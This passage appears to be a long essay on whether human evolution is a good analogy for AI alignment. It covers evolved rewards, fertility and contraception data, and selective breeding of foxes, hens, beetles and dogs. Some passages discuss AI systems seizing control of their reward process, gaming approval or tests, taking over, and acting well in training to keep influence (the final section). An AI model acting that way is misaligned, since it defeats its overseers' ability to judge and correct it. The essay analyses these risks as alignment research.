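Selection favours the y that makes the animal reproduce most often, which satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

So when the animal is exactly undecided, eating and not eating should in fact be equally good on average. If the animal's estimates are already right in such cases, the best y is zero, and the animal should care only about reproducing. If it tends to underrate eating when undecided, it does better with a liking for food.

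In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The true q is always one third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The best y is then one third. Calculating how often the animal reproduces shows both the benefit of this liking and the harm it does later.

| What the animal knows about q | Value of eating (y) | Chance of reproducing (%) |
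|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50.0 |
| Nothing | 1/3 | 52.5 |
| The true value | 0 | 55.6 |
| The true value | 1/3 | 50.0 |

A liking for food partly makes up for the animal's ignorance. But if the animal learns the true q and keeps the liking, it always eats, and does no better than it did with neither the knowledge nor the liking. Knowledge can spread through a human population in a few years, while an inherited liking takes many generations to change. The last row of the table is therefore a simple model of someone who understands nutrition and still overeats.

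Samuelson and Swinkels argue that, as in Yudkowsky's example of rotten food, selection can adjust a liking much more easily than it can supply knowledge. Building a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take vastly more trial and error than slightly increasing an animal's liking for carrots. The economist Arthur Robson adds that even a good learner who relied only on the number of their descendants would have just a handful of results in a lifetime, whereas every meal gives immediate information about food.

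The theory also predicts stranger goals, such as an urge to eat that grows stronger when food is in sight. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of cashews, which are hard to resist in a bowl on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. An ancestor could learn whether hunting was dangerous that month, but he could learn little about the risk of famine from a few good years. He therefore did well to trust his own judgement about whether to hunt, and to eat whatever was already in front of him. This urge produces both behaviours.

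These results depend on Samuelson and Swinkels's assumption that the animal must process all its information by one rule, a simplified version of a real limit. They find that without such a limit, an animal that wants only descendants would do strictly better. Their argument for intermediate goals therefore applies to learners that understand the world poorly.

### Experiments that evolve a reward

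Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether the best reward for a learner is fitness itself. They defined the best reward function as

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

where h is the history of one agent's life as it learns from reward r, F is the fitness of that history, and the average E runs over the environments the agent might be born into. The agent never receives F. It learns only from r, while an outer search compares reward functions by the fitness they lead to.

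In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best gave these rewards:

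| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, and while hungry it lost an extra 0.04 of reward if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind. If the penalty was too large, the agent spent its life drinking and seldom ate. The inherited reward encoded the fact that drinking helps, which was true in every environment, while each agent learned where its own water was.

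The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food appeared inside closed boxes, and in one version no food appeared for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with that reward practised on empty boxes and were ready when food arrived, while agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

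Singh and colleagues used Q-learning, which finds the best behaviour for its reward given unlimited time. The thirst penalty therefore helped mainly because the agent's life was short, which matches Robson's argument. The agent would also keep its dislike of thirst in a new world where thirsty animals could eat, and so would waste time walking to the water. But Singh and colleagues tried every reward function on a list instead of letting rewards evolve, so their results show which rewards selection would favour but not whether it would find them.

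In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated animals whose inherited goals could evolve. Each animal had two small neural networks. The evaluation network, fixed at birth, scored how good the animal's situation was. The action network controlled the animal's movements and learned during life to repeat those that improved the score. Animals inherited the evaluation network and the action network's starting weights, with mutations. They lived among carnivores, plants they could eat and trees they could hide in. Populations with both learning and evolution outlasted those missing one or both, but Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests.

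In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world and ran each type of population 4,000 times, stopping every run at 2,000 steps.

| Type of population | Mean survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
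| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution with learning did best, as in the original, but gained only 60 steps over learning alone. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. The short runs allowed few generations of selection, so these figures probably understate what evolved goals can contribute. They also don't separate the effect of inheriting goals from that of inheriting starting behaviour.

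In all these simulations except Ackley and Littman's world and its reconstruction, the experimenter scores the agents and picks the winners. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) returns to a more natural design, in which agents inherit a mutated copy of a parent's reward function, learn from it, reproduce, and die of hunger or old age.

### Selection on a choice between two goals

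An agent with more than one goal also needs some way to choose when its goals conflict. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study how selection would shape that choice among copies of an AI agent. Each copy either completes a task or obeys a rule of conduct. In their main example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. The outcome is the same for every copy in a generation. Copies that made the rewarded choice produce m new copies each, and the rest produce none. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth rate is

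ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

Long-run growth is highest when f, the share of copies that choose the task, is 0.8. With m = 2, the population then grows by about 21 per cent per generation. If 99 per cent of copies choose the task, it shrinks by about 21 per cent per generation, and if all of them do, it dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Yet a single copy that always chose the task would have an 80 per cent chance of reward, against 68 per cent under the mixture. Selection can therefore favour behaviour that does not maximise an individual's chance of reward.

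Brennan and colleagues then compare agents that choose between the task and the rule in different ways. One agent gives each a fixed weight. If the task's weight is positive, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even in situations where humans never reward breaking it. Another agent keeps count of what the environment has rewarded in each situation. With enough experience, its choices approach the best mixture, which fixed weights generally can't reach when some rules are strict and others allow exceptions. This is one reason selection might leave such choices to learning instead of fixing them at birth.

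The model fits AI systems better than it fits animals, because each copy of the agent inherits what earlier copies learned. This inheritance also makes the learned choice easier to undo. If developers later train the agent in a test environment that rewards only the task, each round pushes it back towards ignoring the rule, although a longer history of reward for good conduct takes proportionally longer to reverse.

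### Two ways to map evolution onto AI

People who agree on how genes, learning and values are connected can still disagree about which part of AI development natural selection resembles. Pope compares natural selection to AI research, in which people choose the architecture, the reward and the training code. In this comparison, a human lifetime corresponds to a training run. CuriousApe11 suggested the same comparison, and compared gradient descent to the rules by which brain connections change.

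On this mapping, a person born in a modern city is a new system trained from the start on different data, rather than a system trained on the savanna and then moved to a new setting. Pope argues that two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does between two settings, so people who treat the human case as a single training run will expect AI systems to be less predictable than they are. Even on this mapping, a reward that produced good results with one set of experiences may produce bad ones with another.

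Pope also draws on evidence from how individual people acquire values, noting that there are billions of human lives to study and only one evolution of humans. People who grow up fond of dogs seldom come to want a world without them. People also don't simply pursue reward, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a member of their family. In 2022 Pope put about 60 per cent of the weight on evidence from human learning, 4 per cent on evolution and 36 per cent on other sources, and later gave more weight to results from machine learning.

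However, human learning uses reward circuitry that natural selection refined over millions of generations, and the rewards AI developers use have no such history. People's stable affections may owe as much to that circuitry as to learning in general, so human learning does not offer reassurance about AI independently of selection.

The rival mapping compares natural selection to gradient descent, and a lifetime to a single context window, the stretch of text that a language model can process at once. The model picks up information during a conversation or a long task and loses it at the end, as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Only the weights carry over, as the genome does. The likeness is closer in reinforcement learning, because the model works through a whole task before a score changes its weights. If this mapping holds, a system could use learning abilities it gained in training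 to form goals during use that nobody saw in training.

The fit is poor in other respects. A baby learns most of what it will ever know after birth, while a language model starts a conversation with nearly all its knowledge already in its weights. One defender of the mapping accepts this difference but thinks it makes matters worse, because a model's weights mix facts about the world with whatever steers its behaviour.

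Which comparison fits better depends on how much a system learns after its developers stop training it. A chatbot that forgets each question after answering it got almost all of its dispositions from training, as Pope's comparison assumes. Charlie Steiner, replying to CuriousApe11, suggests that evolution may become the better comparison for future systems that do a lot of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that then learns in its own way. An agent that worked for months and kept learning from its results would be more like a person learning over a lifetime, and its developers would have shaped its later goals only indirectly.

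## Whether natural selection failed to align humans

The argument from human evolution starts from the claims that natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness and that humans do not pursue it. Critics dispute both claims. Some deny that selection has an objective at all, and others doubt that it failed, given that there are eight billion people.

### Fitness as a target or a measurement

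In 2023 Kaj Sotala argued that the first claim mistakes fitness, which is a measurement, for the target of selection. Suppose a keeper who prefers pale wings has 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and breeds all the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, each copy of the pale allele leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark allele leaves 32.5. These averages are the alleles' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the keeper selected for pale wings, which were the target. Sotala thinks the same description applies when birds determine which moths survive to breed.

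On this view, selection has favoured many traits, and which ones it favours keeps changing. For example, some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote to protect themselves. Once only immune bacteria remain, those that stop making the toxin save energy and spread. When the toxin has gone, those that stop making the antidote spread too, and then a toxin-maker can invade again. If selection optimises for whichever traits help at the time, we should expect minds that want things that helped, such as sex, children and allies, and humans do want them. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* similarly argues that humans were in effect trained to mate, hunt, make allies and avoid disease, and that they seem to have turned out much as they were trained to be.

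One reply is that the moth keeper picks a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce, whereas with the birds, a colour spreads because moths that have it survive better. In a sooty wood, that colour is dark. When the soot clears, the favoured colour changes, but selection still favours whichever variant leaves more copies.

Reinforcement learning also combines a fixed score with shifting tactics. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against copies of itself may find a trick that beats weak opponents. Training strengthens the trick until the copies learn to defend against it, and then weakens it, though the reward is always for winning. The bacteria's toxin is likewise a tactic, which they drop when they leave more descendants without it. Sotala answered that the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning and later for losing, but this treats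 a change of tactic as a change of objective. Sotala's better point is that a Go program can represent a won board from the start, whereas no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness. This difference affects what selection could produce, not whether it had an objective.

Another critic of Sotala's argument doubts that selecting for "fitness itself" would differ from selecting for particular traits. An animal that grows long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat already has a small part of a general strategy for fitness. Selection favours every such part that an animal can support, but a complete strategy is too complicated for any genome or brain.

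The first claim therefore holds if "optimised for" means only that selection favoured organisms that left more copies, but not if it means that selection had an aim. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a forum user called TekhneMakre, who came to accept that evolution has no preferences about the long-run future and proposed two terms to replace "misaligned". An agent is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it for one thing and it pursues another. It is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it overrides its maker's goals. Humans can only be selection-misaligned with natural selection, but an AI system could be misaligned with its developers in both senses.

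### Executing adaptations

Biologists argued over a similar confusion long before AI researchers did. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, held that an animal carries out the programs it has inherited, whatever the result. Those programs help it to reproduce today only where present conditions resemble the past ones that shaped them. Tooby and Cosmides criticised colleagues who treated animals as though they were striving to maximise their fitness. This mistake is easy to make because selection resembles the pursuit of a goal, and animals do pursue goals.

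Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy. As adults, these people showed little sexual interest in each other. Inbreeding harms offspring, and among hunter-gatherers, children who grew up together were usually relatives. Selection therefore favoured a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in early companions. In the kibbutzim, this mechanism ruled out suitable partners who weren't related. Tooby and Cosmides explain the avoidance by the mechanism and the unusual upbringing, whereas someone who assumed that people maximise fitness would look for a hidden advantage in it.

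They later described organisms as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", a phrase Yudkowsky quotes in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Evolutionary psychologists widely accept this, so the claim that people do not consciously aim at genetic fitness is the least controversial part of the argument. It is harder to say how far people's behaviour departs from what would maximise their fitness.

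### Contraception and family size

Yudkowsky argues that human wants diverged from reproduction with the arrival of modern technology, including contraception. Sotala objects that people limited their families long before that. Among the Ache, who foraged in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children. In 1984 the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy reported that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers often have fewer children than neighbouring farmers, because foragers have to carry and feed a child for years, while a farmer's child can soon work. Sotala concludes that selection gave humans a way of weighing children against other things, and that this mechanism works as it always has.

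Having fewer children can increase fitness. A mother who has to carry a toddler on long walks may raise more children to adulthood if she spaces out her births. If modern parents were making the same trade-off, those with small families would eventually have more descendants. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, following their families over four generations. The descendants of people with few children were better educated and better off, but they were no more numerous than the descendants of people with larger families.

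Modern parents do not do badly by past standards, though. The human population grew from very roughly 5 million in 10,000 BC to 600 million in 1700. If a generation is 25 years, the population grew by about 1 per cent per generation, so the average woman had about 2.02 children who lived to have children of their own. She gave birth to many more, but most died young or left no children. A modern couple with two healthy children comes close to that average.

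We can see how far a couple departs from maximising fitness by comparing the number of children they have with the number they could have raised. In the early twentieth century the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America that rejected contraception, averaged about ten births per married woman. A couple who could raise ten children but choose to have two leave a fifth as many gene copies as they could have.

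Few people even want ten children. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 45 per cent of American adults said the ideal family has three or more children, but very few said five or more. American women were having about 1.6 children each, so many families are smaller than people's stated ideal. In a 2022 study of adults in Michigan, about 22 per cent neither had nor wanted children. Most of the others had children or hoped to, which supports Sotala's view that the wish for children survived contraception. However, people generally want only a few children, and they want other things too.

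Knowing about evolution does not seem to make people try to have more children. In *Natural selection against natural selection*, Razib Khan tabulated answers from a large American survey. People who were sure that humans evolved from animals had 1.40 children on average, and people who were sure that humans did not had 2.12. Religion, age and education probably explain much of the gap, but the people who best understood that selection had favoured reproduction in their ancestors still did not pursue it.

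### Sperm donation and adoption

Sperm donation is a cleaner test than family size of whether men want above all to spread their genes, because a donor can have many genetic children without raising any of them. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children. If spreading their genes were what men wanted most, they would compete to donate as he did. *A lot of people want kids*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's book supplement, observes that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. People compete far harder for promotions and places at elite universities than to donate.

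Cannell counters that some men do go to great lengths to spread their genes, including fertility doctors who committed crimes by secretly using their own sperm. Such cases show that a human mind can come close to pursuing genetic fitness. But they are rare and widely regarded with disgust, so they are weak evidence of what most people want.

Adoption often fits kin selection well. In 1980 the anthropologist Joan Silk found that people in the Pacific islands mostly adopted the children of close relatives. But some parents devote years of care to an adopted child who is unrelated to them, which shows that wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. These parents are still acting on a disposition that selection favoured, because a helpless child in an ancestral household was usually kin.

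Parents care for their own children out of the same disposition. A father who sits up with a sick baby does it for the baby's sake. Selection explains why he cares about the baby, but, as a commenter on *Some humans are fitness maximizers* points out, this doesn't make the reason his care evolved his own reason for acting.

### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell argues that all these cases overlook the success of the species, which is what counts because selection always works through many individuals, most of which fail in most species. Cannell considers humans an enormous success as a species, with a population more than 10,000 times that of a typical ape. That figure is about right. UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) puts the world population at nearly 8.2 billion in mid-2024, and there are at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees,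 so people outnumber them by at least about 27,000 to one.

Cannell also suggests that a real failure might have been a species that became clever enough to satisfy its desires without reproducing, and then died out. Archaeologists would find its ruins, perhaps cities built by intelligent dinosaurs, but they have found none. This is weak evidence, since human-level intelligence may have evolved only once, and a species that had already died out this way could not be discussing the question.

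TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose that carriers of a gene always leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but that everyone's number of offspring falls by 20 per cent as the gene spreads through the whole population. Once every animal carries the gene, each leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before. Cannell replies that groups and species also compete, which works against such genes. It does, but most of the selection that built human brains was between individuals within a population. Relative frequency also can't measure the success of a whole species, because the shares of all the alleles at one place in the genome always add up to 100 per cent. Cannell therefore has to use total numbers to call humanity a success, but selection on our ancestors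 mostly did not depend on total numbers.

The growth is also weak evidence of what people wanted. Humans developed farming, medicine and machines because these help with almost any goal, and the population grew as a result. In *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux writes that the population grows very fast when mortality declines while birth rates stay much the same. This growth happened because more babies survived, not because parents suddenly wanted more descendants.

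Birth rates then fell as well. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, and its summary of results gives an 80 per cent chance that the population will peak this century. Newer estimates are lower. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN does. They caution that the exact year in which fertility crosses below the replacement rate is uncertain, because estimates differ by a few hundredths of a child (*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*).

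Cannell thinks it is circular to count a future decline against humans, since nobody has observed it yet. TekhneMakre answers that people's present intentions are evidence. Fertility has also already dropped as people gained more control over it.

Selection could eventually reverse the decline in fertility. Cannell expects that if other drives fail, genes that make people want many children will spread. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth, in *We are not the boss of natural selection. It is unpwnable*, explains that selection continues despite medicine and birth control because some people still leave more descendants than others. But selection is slow compared with the fall in global fertility, which dropped by a third in 34 years. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Genetic variants linked to longer education were becoming rarer, because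 people who carried more of them had fewer children and had them later. The average genetic score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or one standard deviation in 1,000 years, though Kong and colleagues thought the true rate might be two or three times higher.

The size of the human population shows that minds with goals other than fitness can still achieve high fitness for a long time, but not that they will continue to do so once they have better ways to get what they want.

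### Replacing DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaving the child's personality intact and making the child immune to disease. They expect that most parents would accept it once it had proved safe and cheap. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) similarly asks whether you would feel that almost everything you valued about your children had been lost if they were going to move from biology to silicon. He also imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible, which a true maximiser of genetic fitness would be delighted to accept.

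People's answers to imaginary offers are weak evidence of how they would behave, partly because they have social reasons to give a respectable answer. The DNA case also leaves open what counts as a copy. Genes matter to selection because they carry heritable information, so if the new machinery carried the same information and passed it on, one could argue that the child's genes had survived in another material.

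Byrnes, replying to Cannell, argues that this question has no right answer. Everything that happened in evolution fits equally well with a process that rewarded copies made of DNA, one that also rewarded DNA copies in accurate simulations, or one that rewarded copies in any material that works like DNA. These objectives would differ only in some future situation, much as "reach a door" and "reach something red" differ only once the maze contains a blue door.

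In *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, Katja Grace suggests that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humans could do extremely well by that standard because they may one day spread through the galaxy. But survival is useful for almost any goal, so a species with quite different goals would also do well. And if we decide what selection was "for" only after seeing the outcome, no outcome could count as a failure.

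A clearer version of the thought experiment would remove the inherited information as well as the molecule. Adoption already does this, and many adoptive parents love their children no less. Yet many couples go through years of fertility treatment to have a child who is genetically theirs. People care about passing on something of themselves, but this is one wish among several, and some give it up quite readily.

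### Which standard matters to an AI developer

Much of the disagreement comes from judging humans by different standards.

| | Pursues fitness as such | Pursues things once linked to fitness | Reproductive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple with two children who use contraception | No | Yes | Near the ancestral average, well below what was possible |
| Man who never considers donating sperm | No | Yes | Far below what was possible |
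| Couple who adopt an unrelated child | No | Yes | No gene copies through that child |
| Humanity so far | No | Yes | Far more numerous than any other ape |

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly apply the first standard, Sotala the second and Cannell the third.

A developer has little reason to want an AI system to pursue its outer objective for its own sake. Reward is usually a rough measure of what the developer wants, and a system that cared about reward itself might seize control of the process that assigns it. So the fact that humans don't pursue fitness for its own sake is not, on its own, the kind of failure a developer should fear.

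The second standard is reassuring only if training rewarded the right things. Parents' love for their children has survived enormous changes in how people live, and instilling a comparable concern for people in an AI system would be a major achievement. But the taste for sugar has survived too, and it now harms people's health. Developers who reward a system for pleasing human raters or passing automated tests may give it a lasting desire for approval or for passed tests.

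A developer ultimately needs good results, as in the third standard, but those results must also stay good when the system gains options it lacked in training. The system's motives matter because they are among the few clues to how it will use those options. By this stricter standard, humans did well when they could hardly satisfy their desires without having children, but much less well once they had contraception.

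The harm from a similar shortfall in an AI system would depend on which quality fell short. A system that was only a fifth as helpful as it could be would be disappointing, but one that respected human life only when nothing else competed with it would be a disaster. Soares expects something closer to the disaster, because a powerful system that pursues its own goals to the extreme will exaggerate any difference between them and ours. Byrnes thinks that pursuing a close substitute for the intended goal may sometimes turn out well, but that it fails badly in many other cases, especially when a system can invent new technology and reshape the world.

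Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AIs. In a large population, people with unusual goals partly cancel each other out, and he expects the same of AIs. In the dialogue he considers a single medieval person who suddenly takes over the world by magic. He gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness. He accepts that the equivalent odds for AI would mean a high risk of catastrophe, but thinks such a takeover unlikely.

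## What selective breeding shows

Animal breeders choose which traits to select for, control the surroundings in which the animals show them, and can change the criteria when a generation turns out badly. AI developers have similar control over training data and rewards, whereas nobody decided what natural selection should favour in human ancestors or checked the results. Breeding still works by selecting genomes, as natural selection does, so it shows what deliberate choice can add to selection while most of the process stays the same.

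Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, compared training to selective breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks that if people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction), those humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He finds it plausible that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it would fail only at a level very far beyond present human abilities.

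Christiano gives this as a judgement and hardly argues for it. It depends on breeders who become more capable along with the population they breed, and who never stop checking it. Elsewhere in the essay he says AI training can work like this, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. Nobody was supervising human evolution, so nobody adjusted the selection when contraception arrived.

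### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known attempt to breed friendliness began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started selecting silver foxes in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later took over the experiment, described it in 1999. The first foxes were 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters offered each pup food by hand, tried to stroke it, and graded its reaction. They usually bred from no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so handling could not explain why later generations were tamer.

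By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the researchers had to add a new top grade, "elite". Elite pups made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time Trut wrote. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive.

Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which nobody had selected for. Many biologists took this as evidence that selecting for tameness also produces these features. In 2020 Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson, Raymond Coppinger and Elinor Karlsson challenged that conclusion. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and found that tame behaviour and white patches had existed there long before 1959.

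Their criticism doesn't change the fact that the foxes became tamer, but it makes the result less impressive. Belyaev strengthened a friendliness that farmed foxes already had to some degree, rather than turning wild animals into friendly ones in ten generations. AI developers may be in a similar position when they fine-tune a pretrained model, since human text contains plenty of friendly behaviour to strengthen, and plenty of unfriendly behaviour too.

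### Hens chosen singly and by the cage

Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can leave a farmer with fewer eggs overall. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that this happens because the most productive hens in a shared coop are the nastiest, and they peck and cannibalise the others. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* also cites evidence that selection for egg production made hens more dominant and aggressive.

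*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* distinguishes a gene's direct effect on the animal that carries it from its associative effect on the animals around it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gene for bullying makes a hen lay 10 more eggs a year and makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 2 fewer. A breeder who compares individual hens will favour the gene, because a bully lays more eggs than her victims. Once every hen carries it, each gains 10 eggs from her own bullying and loses 16 to the bullying of the others, so each lays 6 fewer than before.

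The remedy is to select hens by the performance of their whole cage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. He housed each father's daughters together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did. This selected against bullying genes, because a bully's victims were her sisters and their lost eggs lowered the family's score.

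Annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens that lived alone and could not be pecked. Annual egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of this gain came from longer survival, which doubled from an average of 169 days to 348, while the rate of laying rose by about a third. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation. Muir concluded that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of such hens.

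An experiment with Japanese quail came closer to running selection on individuals alongside selection on groups, which Muir's experiment did not do. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines bred for weight at six weeks while their access to food was restricted. Researchers selected one line only on each bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and the other also on its effect on its companions. Over 23 cycles, the second line gained 0.52 grams per hatch, or about 12 grams in all. The first line gained nothing, and its deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. Both figures are only about twice their standard errors, but a later experiment on the same population confirmed the results.

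*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes a similar result in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant whose leaf area responded to selection on groups but not on individuals.

### Flour beetles and the cannibalism story

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Wade selected whole populations of flour beetles every 37 days, some for having many adults and others for few. After nine rounds, the populations selected for many adults averaged 178 and those selected for few averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014). Populations that Wade did not select as groups also shrank, from over 200 adults to about 50.

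Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* made the experiment famous among alignment researchers. Some biologists had hoped that selection between groups would lead animals to limit their own breeding for the common good. According to Yudkowsky, beetles selected for small populations instead evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

Wade's averages do not fit this story well. Adults from the populations selected for small size ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than adults from the unselected populations, and at about the same rates as adults from the populations selected for large size. These averages may hide differences between populations, which may have become small in different ways. Goldsby and colleagues write that cannibalism was more common when the experimenter favoured small populations, but cannibalism was only one of four traits that changed. Wade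 selected populations for leaving few adults, regardless of whether they bred with restraint, and the beetles did leave few adults. But the experiment is poor evidence that selecting for small populations made the beetles more cannibalistic than they would otherwise have become.

The unselected populations are more informative. A beetle that eats a rival's young gains food and removes a competitor, so selection between individuals can favour cannibalism even if it shrinks the population.

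Goldsby and colleagues studied the same conflict with self-copying computer programs in 400 groups. Each program could perform one of five tasks, and some tasks earned it more running time than others. When only this reward applied, groups performed an average of 0.8 different tasks. When the researchers also copied whole groups according to the variety of tasks they performed, the average rose to 4.5. This increase depended on keeping the groups separate. When 20 per cent of new programs were placed in a different group, the average fell to about 2 under the same rule for copying groups.

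### What the measure leaves out

In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist cites the hens and beetles as evidence against the assumption that training for something produces it. The optimist answers that the breeders were careless, because the easiest way for a hen to beat her neighbours is to bully them, and anyone who had thought about the selection they were applying could have predicted the bullying.

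The hen results largely support the optimist's view. Selection worked well when the score included the harm a hen did and badly when it did not. For any reward, it is therefore useful for a developer to ask whether a system could score higher by making something else worse. Scoring the whole cage only partly solves the problem. Muir's method would do nothing about hens that harmed birds in the next cage, because those losses would fall outside the family's score. A reward based on users' approval has the same gap if an answer pleases the user but harms a third person.

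Breeding can also go wrong without causing harm to others, through the correlated changes that Lande's equation describes. Pigs bred for lean growth were more prone to fear, anxiety and a stress disorder, and their altered muscles produced poor-quality meat. Breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs and bulldogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

Some defenders of the argument from human evolution use the tiger to argue that selection constrains only the traits the selector can perceive. Tigers' prey can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them bright orange to human eyes. An AI system could likewise pass every test its developers thought of and still be strange in ways they never examined. These defenders add that a dog breeder at least starts with a dog, whose basic nature is known, while a neural network could turn out in many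 more ways.

The tiger example shows that an unmeasured trait can be surprising, but not that surprising traits are common or dangerous. A simplicity bias also makes some possible networks far more likely than others. And developers can give a network billions of examples of what they want, which no breeder can do for a dog, but they still have to know which examples to choose.

Muir could correct the selection because dead hens are easy to count. But even a visible fault can persist if correcting it costs money. *The Role of Genetic Selection on Agonistic Behavior and Welfare* reports that researchers have bred lines with less harmful behaviour, but that commercial breeders would not adopt this approach unless it improved production as well as welfare.

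### Dogs cannot outwit their breeders

Dogs are the longest-running case of breeding for something like alignment. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and less cortisol, a stress hormone, and seeing a human face raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most breeds that do were bred for aggression. Supporters of the breeding comparison argue that dogs should be judged by how well they suit the people who bred them, and that they turned out rather well by this standard. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that if we bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, they would still be approximately loyal when they began to surpass us.

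No breeder has tested that, because every dog so far has been less capable than its owner, who controls its food and whether it goes out. A dog far more intelligent than people might still love its owner and yet prefer one who stayed home and played with it all day. Supporters of the comparison concede that such dogs might replace humans with ideal owners. They answer that breeders would have many generations to notice and correct the problem, which is the same condition Christiano sets.

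The fox experiment raises a related doubt. The experimenters graded tameness while standing in front of the animal, and a fox pup does not know that its grade decides whether it will breed. A more intelligent animal that understood the test could act tame whatever it felt. Christiano accepts a version of this problem for AI, agreeing with Yudkowsky that, at some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training because doing so preserves their influence. Beyond that level, good behaviour in front of the breeder is weak evidence of motive, and the programme works only if the breeders can find other evidence.

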